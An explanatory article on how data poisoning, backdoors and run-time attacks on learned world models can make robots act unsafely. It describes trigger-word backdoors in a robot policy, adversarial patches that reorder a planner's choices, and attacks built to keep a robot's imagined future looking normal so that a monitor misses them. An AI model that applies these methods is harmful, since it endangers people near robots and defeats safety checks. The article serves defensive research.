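# Data poisoning of learned world models in robot learning: how clean training data can still produce unsafe robot behaviour

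## World models in robot learning and how data can be poisoned

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what a robot will observe next, given what it observes now and an action it might take. Real trials are slow, and a bad one can break the robot's arm or the object it is holding, whereas a world model can simulate hundreds of trials without moving the robot. Engineers use world models to plan a robot's movements, to train its policy (the function that maps observations to actions) and to produce extra training data.

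Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. World models give attackers a new way to do this, because a robot that learns or plans from a model's predictions inherits any flaws in them, and the person who checked the original recordings may have found nothing wrong. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes unsafe policies that emerge "despite training on seemingly safe ground truth training data". Most of the direct evidence for such attacks dates from 2026, comes from simulation and appears in preprints.

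### The parts of a world model

Suppose a camera looks down at a robot arm and a cup. An encoder compresses the camera image into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers. A transition model takes this latent state and an action, such as moving the arm 5 cm to the left, and predicts the next latent state. Feeding that prediction back into the model with another action gives a prediction of the state after that. An imagined rollout is a sequence of states predicted this way, without any action in the real environment.

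*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) writes the encoder as $z_t = e_\theta(o_t)$ and the dynamics model as $z_{t+1} = f_\theta(z_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation, $z_t$ the latent state and $a_t$ the action. The paper points out that the robot's controller trains or plans on these latent states alone. If the encoder maps an image to the wrong latent state, no later stage checks it against the image.

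Many models have further parts, such as a reward head, which predicts how much reward each latent state earns. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, whose world model also has a decoder that turns latent states back into images. *TD-MPC2* (2023) has no decoder and trains its model to predict rewards and returns directly (the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, the usual measure of task performance). A decoder makes a model easier to check by eye, because a person can watch decoded video but can't easily interpret a raw latent vector.

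The training data consist of transitions. Each is one recorded step: a state $s$, the action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, give the standard loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\psi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \| P_\psi(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, $i$ indexes them, $\psi$ stands for the model's weights, and $P_\psi(s_i, a_i)$ is the predicted next state. The residual of a single transition is the distance between the recorded and predicted next states, $\| s' - P_\psi(s,a) \|$. In practice $s$ and $s'$ are usually latent states. Other systems vary the formula. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) sums absolute differences instead of squares, and DreamerV3 compares probability distributions, but all of them treat the recorded $s'$ as correct.

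Suppose an attacker alters five of one hundred records of the same push from the same starting state. The cup slides 10 cm in the other ninety-five, but stays put in the altered five. The prediction with the lowest loss is the average, 9.5 cm, so the tampering has little effect. Now suppose that a red sticker lies on the table in those five records and in no others. A flexible enough network can learn to predict 10 cm without the sticker and zero with it, and its error on ordinary scenes does not rise. Real networks share weights across situations and never separate the two cases this neatly, but a handful of records can still matter because they are the model's only evidence about scenes with the sticker.

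World models also differ in the inputs they use to make predictions. An action-conditioned world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, much as a conventional robotics simulator does. A text-conditioned world model takes an image and a written instruction and generates a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. Rathbun and colleagues treat these as the two main paradigms and attack both.

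### Planning, training in imagination and synthetic demonstrations

A planner simulates many candidate action sequences in a world model and executes the start of the best one. The robot takes one action, looks again and plans afresh, a scheme known as model-predictive control. Hu and colleagues write the planner's task as a maximisation. Counting steps from zero, it looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_H$ that make this sum as large as possible:

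$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H$$

Each $r_h$ is the reward for step $h$, calculated from the states the model predicts. Only the starting state comes from the real world. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below one, discounts later rewards, and $H$ is how far ahead the planner looks.

Planners cannot try every possible action sequence, so they test a sample. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidate sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, runs each through the world model and scores the outcomes. It keeps the best few, re-centres the distribution on them and draws again. After several rounds, the distribution has narrowed around one plan. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes this method and a close relative as still the main methods for searching over complicated actions.

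*V-JEPA 2* shows the procedure on real hardware. It first trained an encoder on internet video, then froze it and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm. The planner scored actions by the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal photograph. With 800 samples per round, ten rounds and a horizon of a single step, each action took 16 seconds to compute. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm reached its target position in every trial. For pick-and-place tasks, the planner also received photographs of intermediate goals, and the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. On the grasping task, it succeeded with the box in only a quarter of trials. Each task had only ten trials per laboratory, so the results establish little beyond the fact that the approach works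 on a physical robot.

Planning of this kind is slow. DreamerV3 instead does the work before deployment by training a policy, called the actor, on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a latent state of recorded experience. The actor chooses an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and the reward head predicts the reward. This repeats for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow after the rollout stops. Training then makes the actor favour actions with higher predicted return. Once deployed, the actor picks each action without a search.

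Hafner and colleagues ran one configuration of this algorithm on more than 150 tasks, from simulated locomotion to the video game Minecraft. *RoboJEPA* notes that an earlier project, DayDreamer, applied the method directly to physical robots. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) have since presented a fourth version in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. In DreamerV3, the world model keeps learning from fresh experience while the actor acts, so new experience can correct the model's errors. This correction does not happen when a user downloads a finished world model and trains a policy inside it without updating the model.

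Text-conditioned models serve a different kind of policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It learns mostly by copying demonstrations, which people usually record by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, replace much of that labour in four steps:

1. They fine-tune a video world model on teleoperated recordings of the robot they want to train.
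2. They give the model a starting image and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task.
3. The video has no actions attached, so an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the movements between two frames, supplies them.
4. They train the policy on the resulting pairs of video and actions.

In the tests on real robots, most tasks had only 10 to 13 real recordings. Adding the synthetic data raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on four humanoid tasks and from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a Franka arm. The gain was larger on behaviours that nobody had demonstrated. A policy trained only on pick-and-place recordings scored 11.2% on fourteen new behaviours, such as pouring and ironing, and training on generated videos raised that to 43.2%.

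The generated videos pose a security problem because they show motions that no human performed. A person who reviewed every original recording has not reviewed the motions the policy copies. By default, Jang and colleagues also train the inverse dynamics model on the same recordings as the video model, so one dataset shapes both the generated videos and their action labels. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) replays each generated trajectory in a conventional simulator and discards the physically inconsistent ones. This catches a hand passing through a cup, but there is no obvious reason it would catch a physically sound video of the robot doing something dangerous.

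The uses overlap in practice. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, finds that many models are hard to assign to a single category. It lists evaluation, where a model estimates reward or other feedback, alongside data generation.

### Poisoning, backdoors and attacks at run time

Three terms recur in this literature, and authors do not always distinguish them. One is data poisoning, in which an attack is carried out through the training data. The aim can be crude, such as making the robot worse at everything.

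A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger, such as an object, a colour, a pattern or a word, is present. Riaño and colleagues describe it using an honest model $f$, a tampered model $f^\star$ and an operation $T$ that adds the trigger to an input $x$. The tampered model behaves almost like the honest one on ordinary inputs, $f^\star(x) \approx f(x)$, but gives the output the attacker chose when the trigger is present, $f^\star(T(x)) = y^\star$. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by training the model and then giving it away, which does not involve the victim's data.

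A run-time attack changes the input to the finished model and leaves its training data and weights alone. This is usually called "evasion", and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it separately from data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks. *TRAP* (2026), an example from world-model planning, optimises a small patch that covers part of the camera image, without changing the target world model. The paper describes its setting as a backdoor because the abnormal behaviour appears only when the patch is in view, but nobody has planted anything in the model. This distinction matters because retraining on verified data can help against poisoning but does not by itself stop a patch.

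World models can blur the line between run-time attacks and data poisoning. Suppose an attacker alters an image so that a world model that has not been tampered with generates a dangerous video from it. This is a run-time attack on the world model, but it is also data poisoning for any policy later trained on the video. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, add that this can amplify the attack, because one compromised generator can produce many poisoned training trajectories for policies that were never exposed to the original attack. Their survey also describes how a backdoor can persist after activation, when the robot may store the outcome as legitimate experience and learn from it again.

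### Three poisoned episodes on a real robot arm

Data poisoning can also affect robots that don't use a world model, and these simpler attacks provide a useful comparison. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, poisoned smolVLA, a small open VLA, and tested it on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The task was to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. The training data contained 320 clean episodes and either zero, one or three poisoned ones. In each poisoned episode, they put the trigger word "!Imperio" at the start of the instruction and replaced every recorded action with the same fixed joint position.

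| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Three poisoned episodes, about 1% of the data, were enough to disable the robot with a trigger word. In ninety trials with the word, the robot never placed the brick, and its arm locked into the fixed position. Tests without the word showed nothing unusual. The trigger also worked in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although it appeared only at the start in the poisoned episodes.

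In the top row of the table, the success rate of a model trained on unpoisoned data already fell by almost half when the trigger word appeared in the instruction. The effect of the single poisoned episode is therefore the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%, and measuring it from 50% would overstate it. The evidence is stronger with three poisoned episodes, because the arm did what the attacker had specified instead of merely failing. Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one model and one trigger word. They estimate that the same 1% share of a large community collection would be about 230 episodes, and they leave open whether the attack would still work at that scale.

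Anyone who opened those three episodes would see that they aren't clean, because the instruction contains an odd word and the joint command is the same at every time step. Inspecting the data is therefore a real defence for datasets of this size.

### Where an attacker can get in

Attacks that go through a world model weaken that defence, and how much they weaken it depends on where the attacker gets in.

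| Entry point | Who could tamper | What the victim can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Images later fed to an honest world model | A supplier of teleoperated recordings | The recordings, the untouched model, and the videos or rollouts it generates from them |
| Transitions or video clips used to fine-tune the model | A contributor of data, a compromised logging or aggregation service, an insider with write access | Every record, its residual under the earlier model, and the behaviour of the fine-tuned model |
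| A downloaded checkpoint (a file of trained weights) | Whoever trained or altered the model before its release | The weights and the model's behaviour on the victim's own data, but not the attacker's training data |

Rathbun and colleagues study the case in the top row. Their attacker sells or shares recordings and may change only the video frames, by amounts too small to see. The altered frames either override the user's instruction to a text-conditioned model or distort what an action-conditioned model predicts. The attacker must be white-box, meaning they know the model's weights and can compute its gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input alter the output). That is a strong assumption, but training Cosmos-Predict 2.5, one of the models they attack, took 4,096 high-end processors, so most robot developers will probably use a public model that an attacker can download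 too.

Fine-tuning is easier to attack than the original training. Hu and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model once on a large general dataset and then adapts it periodically with recordings from robots in the field. Their attacker changes the next state in a limited share of the recorded transitions and leaves the current state, action and reward unchanged. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) instead alters the earlier frames in a driving model's training data and keeps the genuine future frames. In both cases, minimising the loss makes the model learn a false connection between what came before and what follows.

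An attacker who supplies a poisoned checkpoint needs no access to the victim's data. Riaño and colleagues assume that the victim trains or runs the controller on clean data, with its own goals and tests, but on top of weights that somebody else prepared. *TrojanWorld* (2026) likewise alters only the world model and freezes the parts of the system that choose actions. This scenario depends more on future developments than the others do. Riaño and colleagues note that few world-model checkpoints are publicly available with a complete control system, and they expect reuse to grow as training becomes more expensive. Rathbun and colleagues say that their image attacks remain unverified in more realistic robot-learning pipelines.

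### What "clean" can mean

Authors use the word "clean" for at least four situations, so the claim that clean data produced an unsafe robot can be true in one sense and false in another.

Rathbun and colleagues use "clean" to mean data that look safe and would train a safe policy if a developer used them directly. An attacker has altered the frames, but the harm appears only after a world model has processed them. A reviewer who watches the recordings, or even trains a trial policy directly on them, will therefore miss it.

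In *BadDreamer*, the action labels, which are the recorded paths from which the driving system learns to steer, stay clean. The attacker visibly alters some of the video by inserting a delivery rider into the earlier frames, so "clean" here means only that checking the labels would reveal nothing. The smolVLA episodes are not clean even in this sense, because Bühler and Schutera replaced their action labels.

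A compromised checkpoint allows the strongest use of the word. The victim's data are unaltered in every respect, and the fault sits entirely in the weights. Checking the data more thoroughly cannot help, because the data contain nothing to find. (Papers on backdoors also speak of "clean" inputs or "clean" performance when they only mean that the trigger is absent.)

Finally, data that nobody has tampered with can still have gaps. The recordings may leave out situations that the robot will meet, and the model's predictions in those situations are guesses. Such situations are called out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. In a mild example from the *V-JEPA 2* experiments, the planner could consider only movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones were relatively unfamiliar to the model. The researchers could take this precaution because they knew where the recordings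 were sparse.

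## How a wrong prediction becomes an unsafe action

Each time a planner replans, it picks the action sequence with the highest predicted return. In shortened form, the choice is

$$a^\star = \arg\max_{a} \hat J(a)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, and $\hat J(a)$ is the return that the world model predicts for it. The formula does not include $J(a)$, the return the robot would actually earn. The planner uses only the order of the predicted returns, not their size. A world model can therefore be wrong about almost everything and still lead to safe choices, as long as the right plan has the highest predicted return. If an unsafe plan has the highest predicted return, the planner will choose it even when the model is almost perfectly accurate.

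### A gap of eight centimetres

In this invented example, a robot arm has to carry a cup past a person, and its planner chooses the plan with the lowest cost (negative reward). The direct path has a cost of 3 and a detour has a cost of 6. To protect people, the engineer adds 10 to the cost of any plan whose predicted gap to a person is below 0.10 m. The true gap on the direct path is 0.08 m, so if the prediction is accurate, the direct path's cost rises to 13 and the planner takes the detour.

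Suppose the world model overestimates the gap by 0.01 m at every step, and the direct path takes three steps. The errors add up to 0.03 m, so the model predicts a gap of 0.11 m and the penalty no longer applies. The planner then chooses the direct path, whose total is 3 against 6 for the alternative. Although the planner and the safety rule both work as designed, the arm passes 0.08 m from the person.

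If only 1% of states carry this error, it adds just 0.1 mm to the average one-step prediction error, so that average would hardly reveal the problem. By contrast, if a model underestimated the cost of every plan by 2, its planner would still choose the detour, because the predicted costs would be 4 for the detour and 11 for the other plan.

The direction of the errors matters too. If the model overestimated the gap at the first and third steps but underestimated it at the second, the predicted gap would be 0.09 m and the planner would choose the detour. Errors in the same direction are more dangerous, and a systematic fault in the training data is a likely cause of them.

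Looking again after each step is of limited help. After the first step, two steps of error remain and the predicted gap is 0.10 m, which is not below the threshold, so the arm continues. The predicted gap falls to 0.09 m and the penalty returns only before the last step, when the arm may have no room left for a detour.

Errors can also grow faster than in this example. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so every step adds a new error $e$ and multiplies the existing one by some factor $L$. After $k$ steps the total is

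$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

With $L = 1$, three steps give the 0.03 m above, and with $L = 2$ they give 0.07 m. The factor is large wherever a tiny difference in position has big consequences, such as whether a gripper touches a cup or just misses it. Because errors grow this way, a model can be accurate for a single step and still fail over a long plan, as *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) deliberately exploits this growth in video world models. It slightly alters the starting image to disrupt how the model generates each segment of video, and later segments build on the damaged ones.

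### How accurate is accurate enough?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea of a wrong ranking into a definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

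In other words, the model favours a policy that is worse in reality.

By the main theorem, if the available policies include all small variations around some policy, a model avoids such reversals only if it ranks those policies in exactly the order of their real returns or predicts the same return for all of them. Unless real and predicted returns always increase in the same direction, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. The result also holds among near-optimal policies, so training a good policy does not rule out reversals.

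A reversal may be too small to matter, however, so the paper also asks when a model can avoid reversals larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. The answer depends on how far ahead the robot plans and on $\delta$, the largest gap between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones for any state and action, on a scale from 0 to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula for the longest safe horizon reduces to

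$$H = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

An error of $\delta = 0.01$ gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and $\delta = 0.0001$ gives 101, so planning roughly ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. Since $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, a fault in 1% of states shortens the safe horizon as much as an equally large error in every state.

The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the formula is not much use as a safety certificate for the robots discussed here. Many of their models predict a single next state rather than a probability distribution over next states. For such a model, $\delta$ is 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, whether by a millimetre or a metre, and the guaranteed horizon shrinks to two steps.

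### Why a search ends up at the model's mistakes

In the gap example, the error happened to lie on a plan that the planner was considering. Searching through many plans makes this common. Suppose that 512 plans are equally good and that the model scores each with an independent random error from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The planner executes the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. That error averages about three standard deviations among 512 plans, compared with about one and a half among ten. Searching more plans therefore makes the model overestimate the chosen plan by more, even though the model has not changed.

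In practice, the model makes similar errors on similar plans, so its errors are not independent. This can worsen the problem for the cross-entropy method, which draws each new batch of candidates around the highest-scoring ones from the previous batch. Once a few candidates land in a region that the model overrates, later rounds sample more from that region. An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need to rely on chance errors, because they only need to make the model score one dangerous plan above the rest.

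Roboticists call it model exploitation when a planner chooses actions that look good only because the learned model is wrong. They knew about it long before anyone studied it as a security problem. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) notes that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found a sequence of actions that, according to the learned model, would let a humanoid float in midair.

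In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in simulation on publicly released world models. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner ran the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round, and the researchers executed its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, success dropped to 28%. Of the problems solved by the plan from at least one round, the 30-round plan failed on 52%.

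They also compared the predicted and true costs of candidate plans. At round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing mostly based on model error.

The cause on Wall was an ordinary flaw in the data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contain the same mismatch. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%. Nobody had attacked this dataset, but a poisoning attacker would want something close to this flaw, because the usual accuracy check misses it while the planner's search still finds it.

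The problem is common but not universal. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the search lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved at some point, and in the other six it lost 8% or less. Replanning also helped. Success on Wall reached 88% when the planner stopped each search after 10 rounds and could plan a second time from wherever the agent had ended up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, and tentatively attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. These remedies work when a mistake leaves the robot free to try again, but they can't undo a collision.

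### Errors that outlive the model

A planner uses the world model at every step, so repairing the model changes the robot's behaviour at once. When a policy is trained on imagined rollouts, the model's errors can shape the policy's weights, and they remain there until someone retrains the policy, even if the world model is repaired or deleted. In the gap example, the faulty rollouts give the direct path a return of −3 instead of −13, so training makes the policy more likely to take that path. Because the same network controls the robot in every scene, the policy may also start passing too close to people in scenes that the model had predicted correctly.

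Policy training can also make a rare model error more frequent. A faulty region might cover only 1% of the recorded states, but if the model predicts high returns there, the policy learns to steer towards it, and the region takes up a growing share of the imagined rollouts. The model's average error on the original recordings does not reflect this shift.

With synthetic data, an unsafe action may not involve ranking plans. A VLA trained on generated videos copies the motions it is shown, without calculating a return or comparing the direct path with the detour. If a video shows the arm passing 8 cm from a person, the inverse dynamics model labels the movement with actions and the policy learns it as the correct way to do the task. The risk depends on how often the faulty motion appears among the demonstrations for similar scenes and instructions, and on whether anything filters it out before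 training. A penalty for coming too close to people helps only if the developer applies it to the generated videos.

### Attacks on finished models

Several groups have tested parts of the path from wrong prediction to unsafe action by disturbing the inputs of a trained model. The attacks below test whether a disturbance inside the model reaches the robot's action, which a poisoning attack also depends on. None of them poisons a world model's training data, so they are not evidence that an attacker could plant the same fault that way.

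*TRAP*, the run-time patch attack introduced earlier, targets the ranking of plans most directly. Lowering the predicted return of every imagined trajectory by the same amount would leave their order unchanged, so the TRAP objective concentrates on the highest-scoring parts of the trajectories, which decide what the planner does. Without that component, the attack loses most of its effect. *TRAP* also reports that many imagined trajectories changed rank when the patch was present.

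| System and simulated task | Fall in return with a random patch | Fall in return with the TRAP patch |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, cheetah running | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2, walker walking | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| DreamerV3, cheetah running | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3, walker walking | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3, the video game Seaquest | 97.2% | 97.5% |

The attack's effect should be compared with that of a random patch. In Seaquest any patch ruins the agent's play, so the result there is not evidence about ranking. On the two tasks that both systems attempted, the attack did far more damage to TD-MPC2, which searches through plans at run time, than to DreamerV3, whose deployed actor does not compare plans. The patch probably works on DreamerV3 by distorting the latent state from which the actor picks its action. The fall in return is more informative than the paper's "attack success rate",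 which counts every episode with a lower return than normal, so a random patch with no average effect can score about 50%.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, tested the synthetic-data route on two models that generate driving videos from a road map and three-dimensional boxes marking the positions of vehicles and other objects. A white-box attacker slightly changes the numerical form of these inputs. The attack first keeps the generation process close to normal so that the video still looks realistic, then steers it towards a chosen change in content. In one example, it turned a green traffic light red. On the more capable model, human raters judged 55% of the targeted attacks successful.

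The researchers then added 800 frames from attacked videos to the training data of a system that detects objects on the road. This poisoned the detector's training data, although the world model itself was never poisoned. The detector's score (mean average precision, out of 100) was 30.4, compared with 31.7 when the added videos were clean. With the other video model, the score was 29.8 with attacked videos, 30.9 with clean ones and 30.2 with no synthetic data. In a separate test of route planning, the collision rate rose from 0.15% to 0.19%, but no car drove the planned routes. All these differences are small, and the reported scores have no margins of error.

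World-action models (WAMs) join prediction and action more closely because they learn to predict future images and output robot actions together. A person or program could therefore check the predicted future for safety before the robot moves. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) presents an attack meant to defeat this check. The attacker sees only the model's outputs and searches for a small change to the camera image that pushes the actions as far as possible from normal. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the attack reduced task success from 96.5% to 43.1%.

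That figure is weak evidence about imagined futures, because it comes from a model that maps images and instructions directly to actions when it runs. Li and colleagues also tested a stealthier variant, which penalises changes to the imagined future, on two models that do generate one. Success fell from 98.1% to 63.0% and from 98.4% to 67.0%. Random noise of the same strength reduced success to 71.0% and 75.2%, so optimisation accounts for about 8 percentage points of each fall. The penalty reduced the imagined future's average deviation from normal by only 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04. The robot's actions went wrong without any extra distortion of the imagined future, but the reduction is too small to describe that future as close to normal.

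The effect of a corrupted prediction depends on how the system uses it. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) compares three systems. In one, the action does not depend on the imagined future, and corrupting that future did not change the action. In another, LaDi-WM, the planner relies heavily on the imagined future, and corrupting it made the robot fail its task, although this was tested on only one task, with 20 episodes at each attack strength. The third, LingBot-VA, showed only a weak link between corrupted predictions and the outcome of the whole task.

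*SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced task success to nearly zero on LingBot-VA and seven other WAMs in simulation. Its white-box attack adds the same faint pattern to every camera image, which pushes part of the robot's movement towards a value chosen by the attacker. The pattern was about half as strong as the image changes in BadWAM, and at that strength BadWAM's attack had little more effect than random noise. A weak link between prediction and action under general corruption therefore does not guarantee protection against an attack optimised to change the action itself.

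To trace how the disturbance reached the action, Dai and colleagues also reran each attacked model with some of its internal values restored from an undisturbed run. In the five models whose actions draw on the imagined future, restoring the values for that future removed 61–94% of the attack's effect. This is the most direct evidence here that a disturbed prediction carries an attack through to the action. But when the researchers also required the attack to keep the imagined future near normal, the result changed in three of the five models. Restoring the values for the current camera frame now removed 87–99% of the effect, while restoring those for the imagined future removed only 9–15%. In those three models, a monitor that checked only the imagined future could miss the attack, because most of the effect reached the action through the values for the current frame.

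## Faults in the data without an attacker

A world model can give a robot dangerous predictions even when nobody has attacked the model. Its training recordings may be accurate but leave out important events, such as collisions. Or they may contain ordinary errors, such as those caused by a camera clock that runs late.

### Thinly covered situations

A dataset's coverage is the range of states and actions it contains examples of. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that poor coverage is the main cause of hallucination, meaning predictions that look plausible but don't match what would really happen. To test this, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks that range from moving objects with an arm to playing arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters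 on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

A world model can fail at each of its stages. The encoder and decoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. In a new maze, for example, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The transition model can ignore the action and predict nearly the same future whatever the robot does, which leaves a planner with no basis for ranking its plans. Over longer rollouts, the model can predict impossible events, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. *MEND* (2026) separates predicted states that no action could produce from states that only a different action could have produced. The second kind is harder to spot by eye because the image shows a state that could be real.

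Hansen and Wang predict these failures with three signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- They decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again and measure how far the result has moved. 
- The model forms each prediction by removing noise in several steps, so they measure how much its estimate of the final answer shifts between steps.
- They repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure how much the answers disagree.

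Busy scenes raise all three signals, so each signal is divided by the amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences, the correlation between each signal and rollout quality was about −0.8. The signals were also scored on how well they pick out failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for rollouts no better than repeating the last frame. Scene motion alone scored 0.93 on the second kind of failure, so the signals add little there.

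These results show that the failures are predictable, but are weaker evidence that thin coverage causes them. In maps of four tasks, the first signal was highest near the edge of the region the recordings covered. But the number of training frames per task, a crude measure of coverage, scored only 0.60 and 0.53 on the two tests. A nearest-neighbour distance, which normally measures how far an example lies from the training data, scored 0.81 and 0.73.

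Changing the data is a better test of the cause. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang continued training with equal sampling from every task. Rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels over the original model, though some of that may come from the longer training. When only the sampling for the transition model differed, the gain was 0.46 decibels. The model's error also grew more when the researchers swapped the actions at random, which shows that it had become more sensitive to actions.

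The model was fine-tuned on 50 new episodes from each of the ten unseen tasks. In one version of the data collection, the world model predicted the outcomes of candidate action sequences, and the simulated robot carried out the sequence with the highest predicted hallucination. The table compares this with other ways of collecting the data. The task scores, which run from 0 to 1, come from a planner that used the fine-tuned model. Acting at random without a model scored 0.118.

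| Source of the new episodes | Rollout quality compared with repeating the last frame (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No new episodes | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Robot stays idle | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with the highest predicted hallucination | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

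Episodes from an idle or random robot made the predicted images far more accurate, yet the planner did worse than before, so better average predictions don't guarantee better plans. Each task score comes from only three episodes, so the smaller differences may be noise. On ten tasks from the original training set, data from an idle robot gave a slightly higher score than the combined data (0.316 against 0.308). The experiments were all in simulation, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings hold for larger models or real robots.

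### Recordings that show only success

Drivers avoid crashes and robot operators try not to drop things, so the events that matter most for safety often have the least data. Suppose the driver brakes in every recording of a car near a barrier. The training loss then includes no error for predictions about what happens without braking, so the model can predict a safe stop there too without any penalty. If it does, a planner using the model would score driving on at full speed as safe and faster than braking.

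In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on a real Franka arm, using tasks such as stacking blocks, scooping snacks into a bowl and wiping marks off a whiteboard. They replayed the recorded actions from 50 clips (30 successes and 20 failures) in an action-conditioned world model and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. A model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. Adding the robot's own attempts to the training data reduced this to one, while correct predictions of real successes fell slightly, from 28 to 26. The second model also had more data, which may explain part of the improvement, but more data alone would not obviously make a model miss more of the real successes.

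The model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations scored better than the original model on every standard measure of video quality, but it still mistook more than half of the failures for successes.

Collecting real crashes to train driving models would be far too dangerous. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) therefore added 88,000 clips from the simulator CARLA to about four million clips of real driving. Some of the simulated cars drove well, while others drove with random steering and speed, which produced the collisions and off-road driving that human recordings lack.

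The simulated clips reduced the distance between the requested path and the path in the generated video from 1.18 to 0.86, measured on real recordings from a dataset not used for training. The real videos scored 0.58. This test used paths that human drivers had taken. For dangerous paths, people compared videos from different models and preferred ReSim's for both realism and following the path. This is evidence that the crashes looked convincing, but it can't show that a real car would have crashed in the same way.

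A further test used ReSim to choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each policy's plan, and a separate network scored the videos. The chosen plans earned 74.1 points out of 100, compared with 69.7 for a version of ReSim trained without simulated data. Always picking the better plan would have earned 94.2, so most of the possible improvement had not been achieved.

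Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*. When a planner or simulator supplies an impossible path, such as one straight through a guardrail, a video model trained on safe driving may show the car melting into the rail. Their system, PhyGenesis, first corrects the path so that the car hits the rail and stops. To train the corrector, they took simulated collisions, extended each car's path as if the impact had never happened, and had the network recover the true path. The average path error, including height and rotation, fell from 1.78 to 0.65 on one set of simulated collisions and from 1.05 to 0.86 on another.

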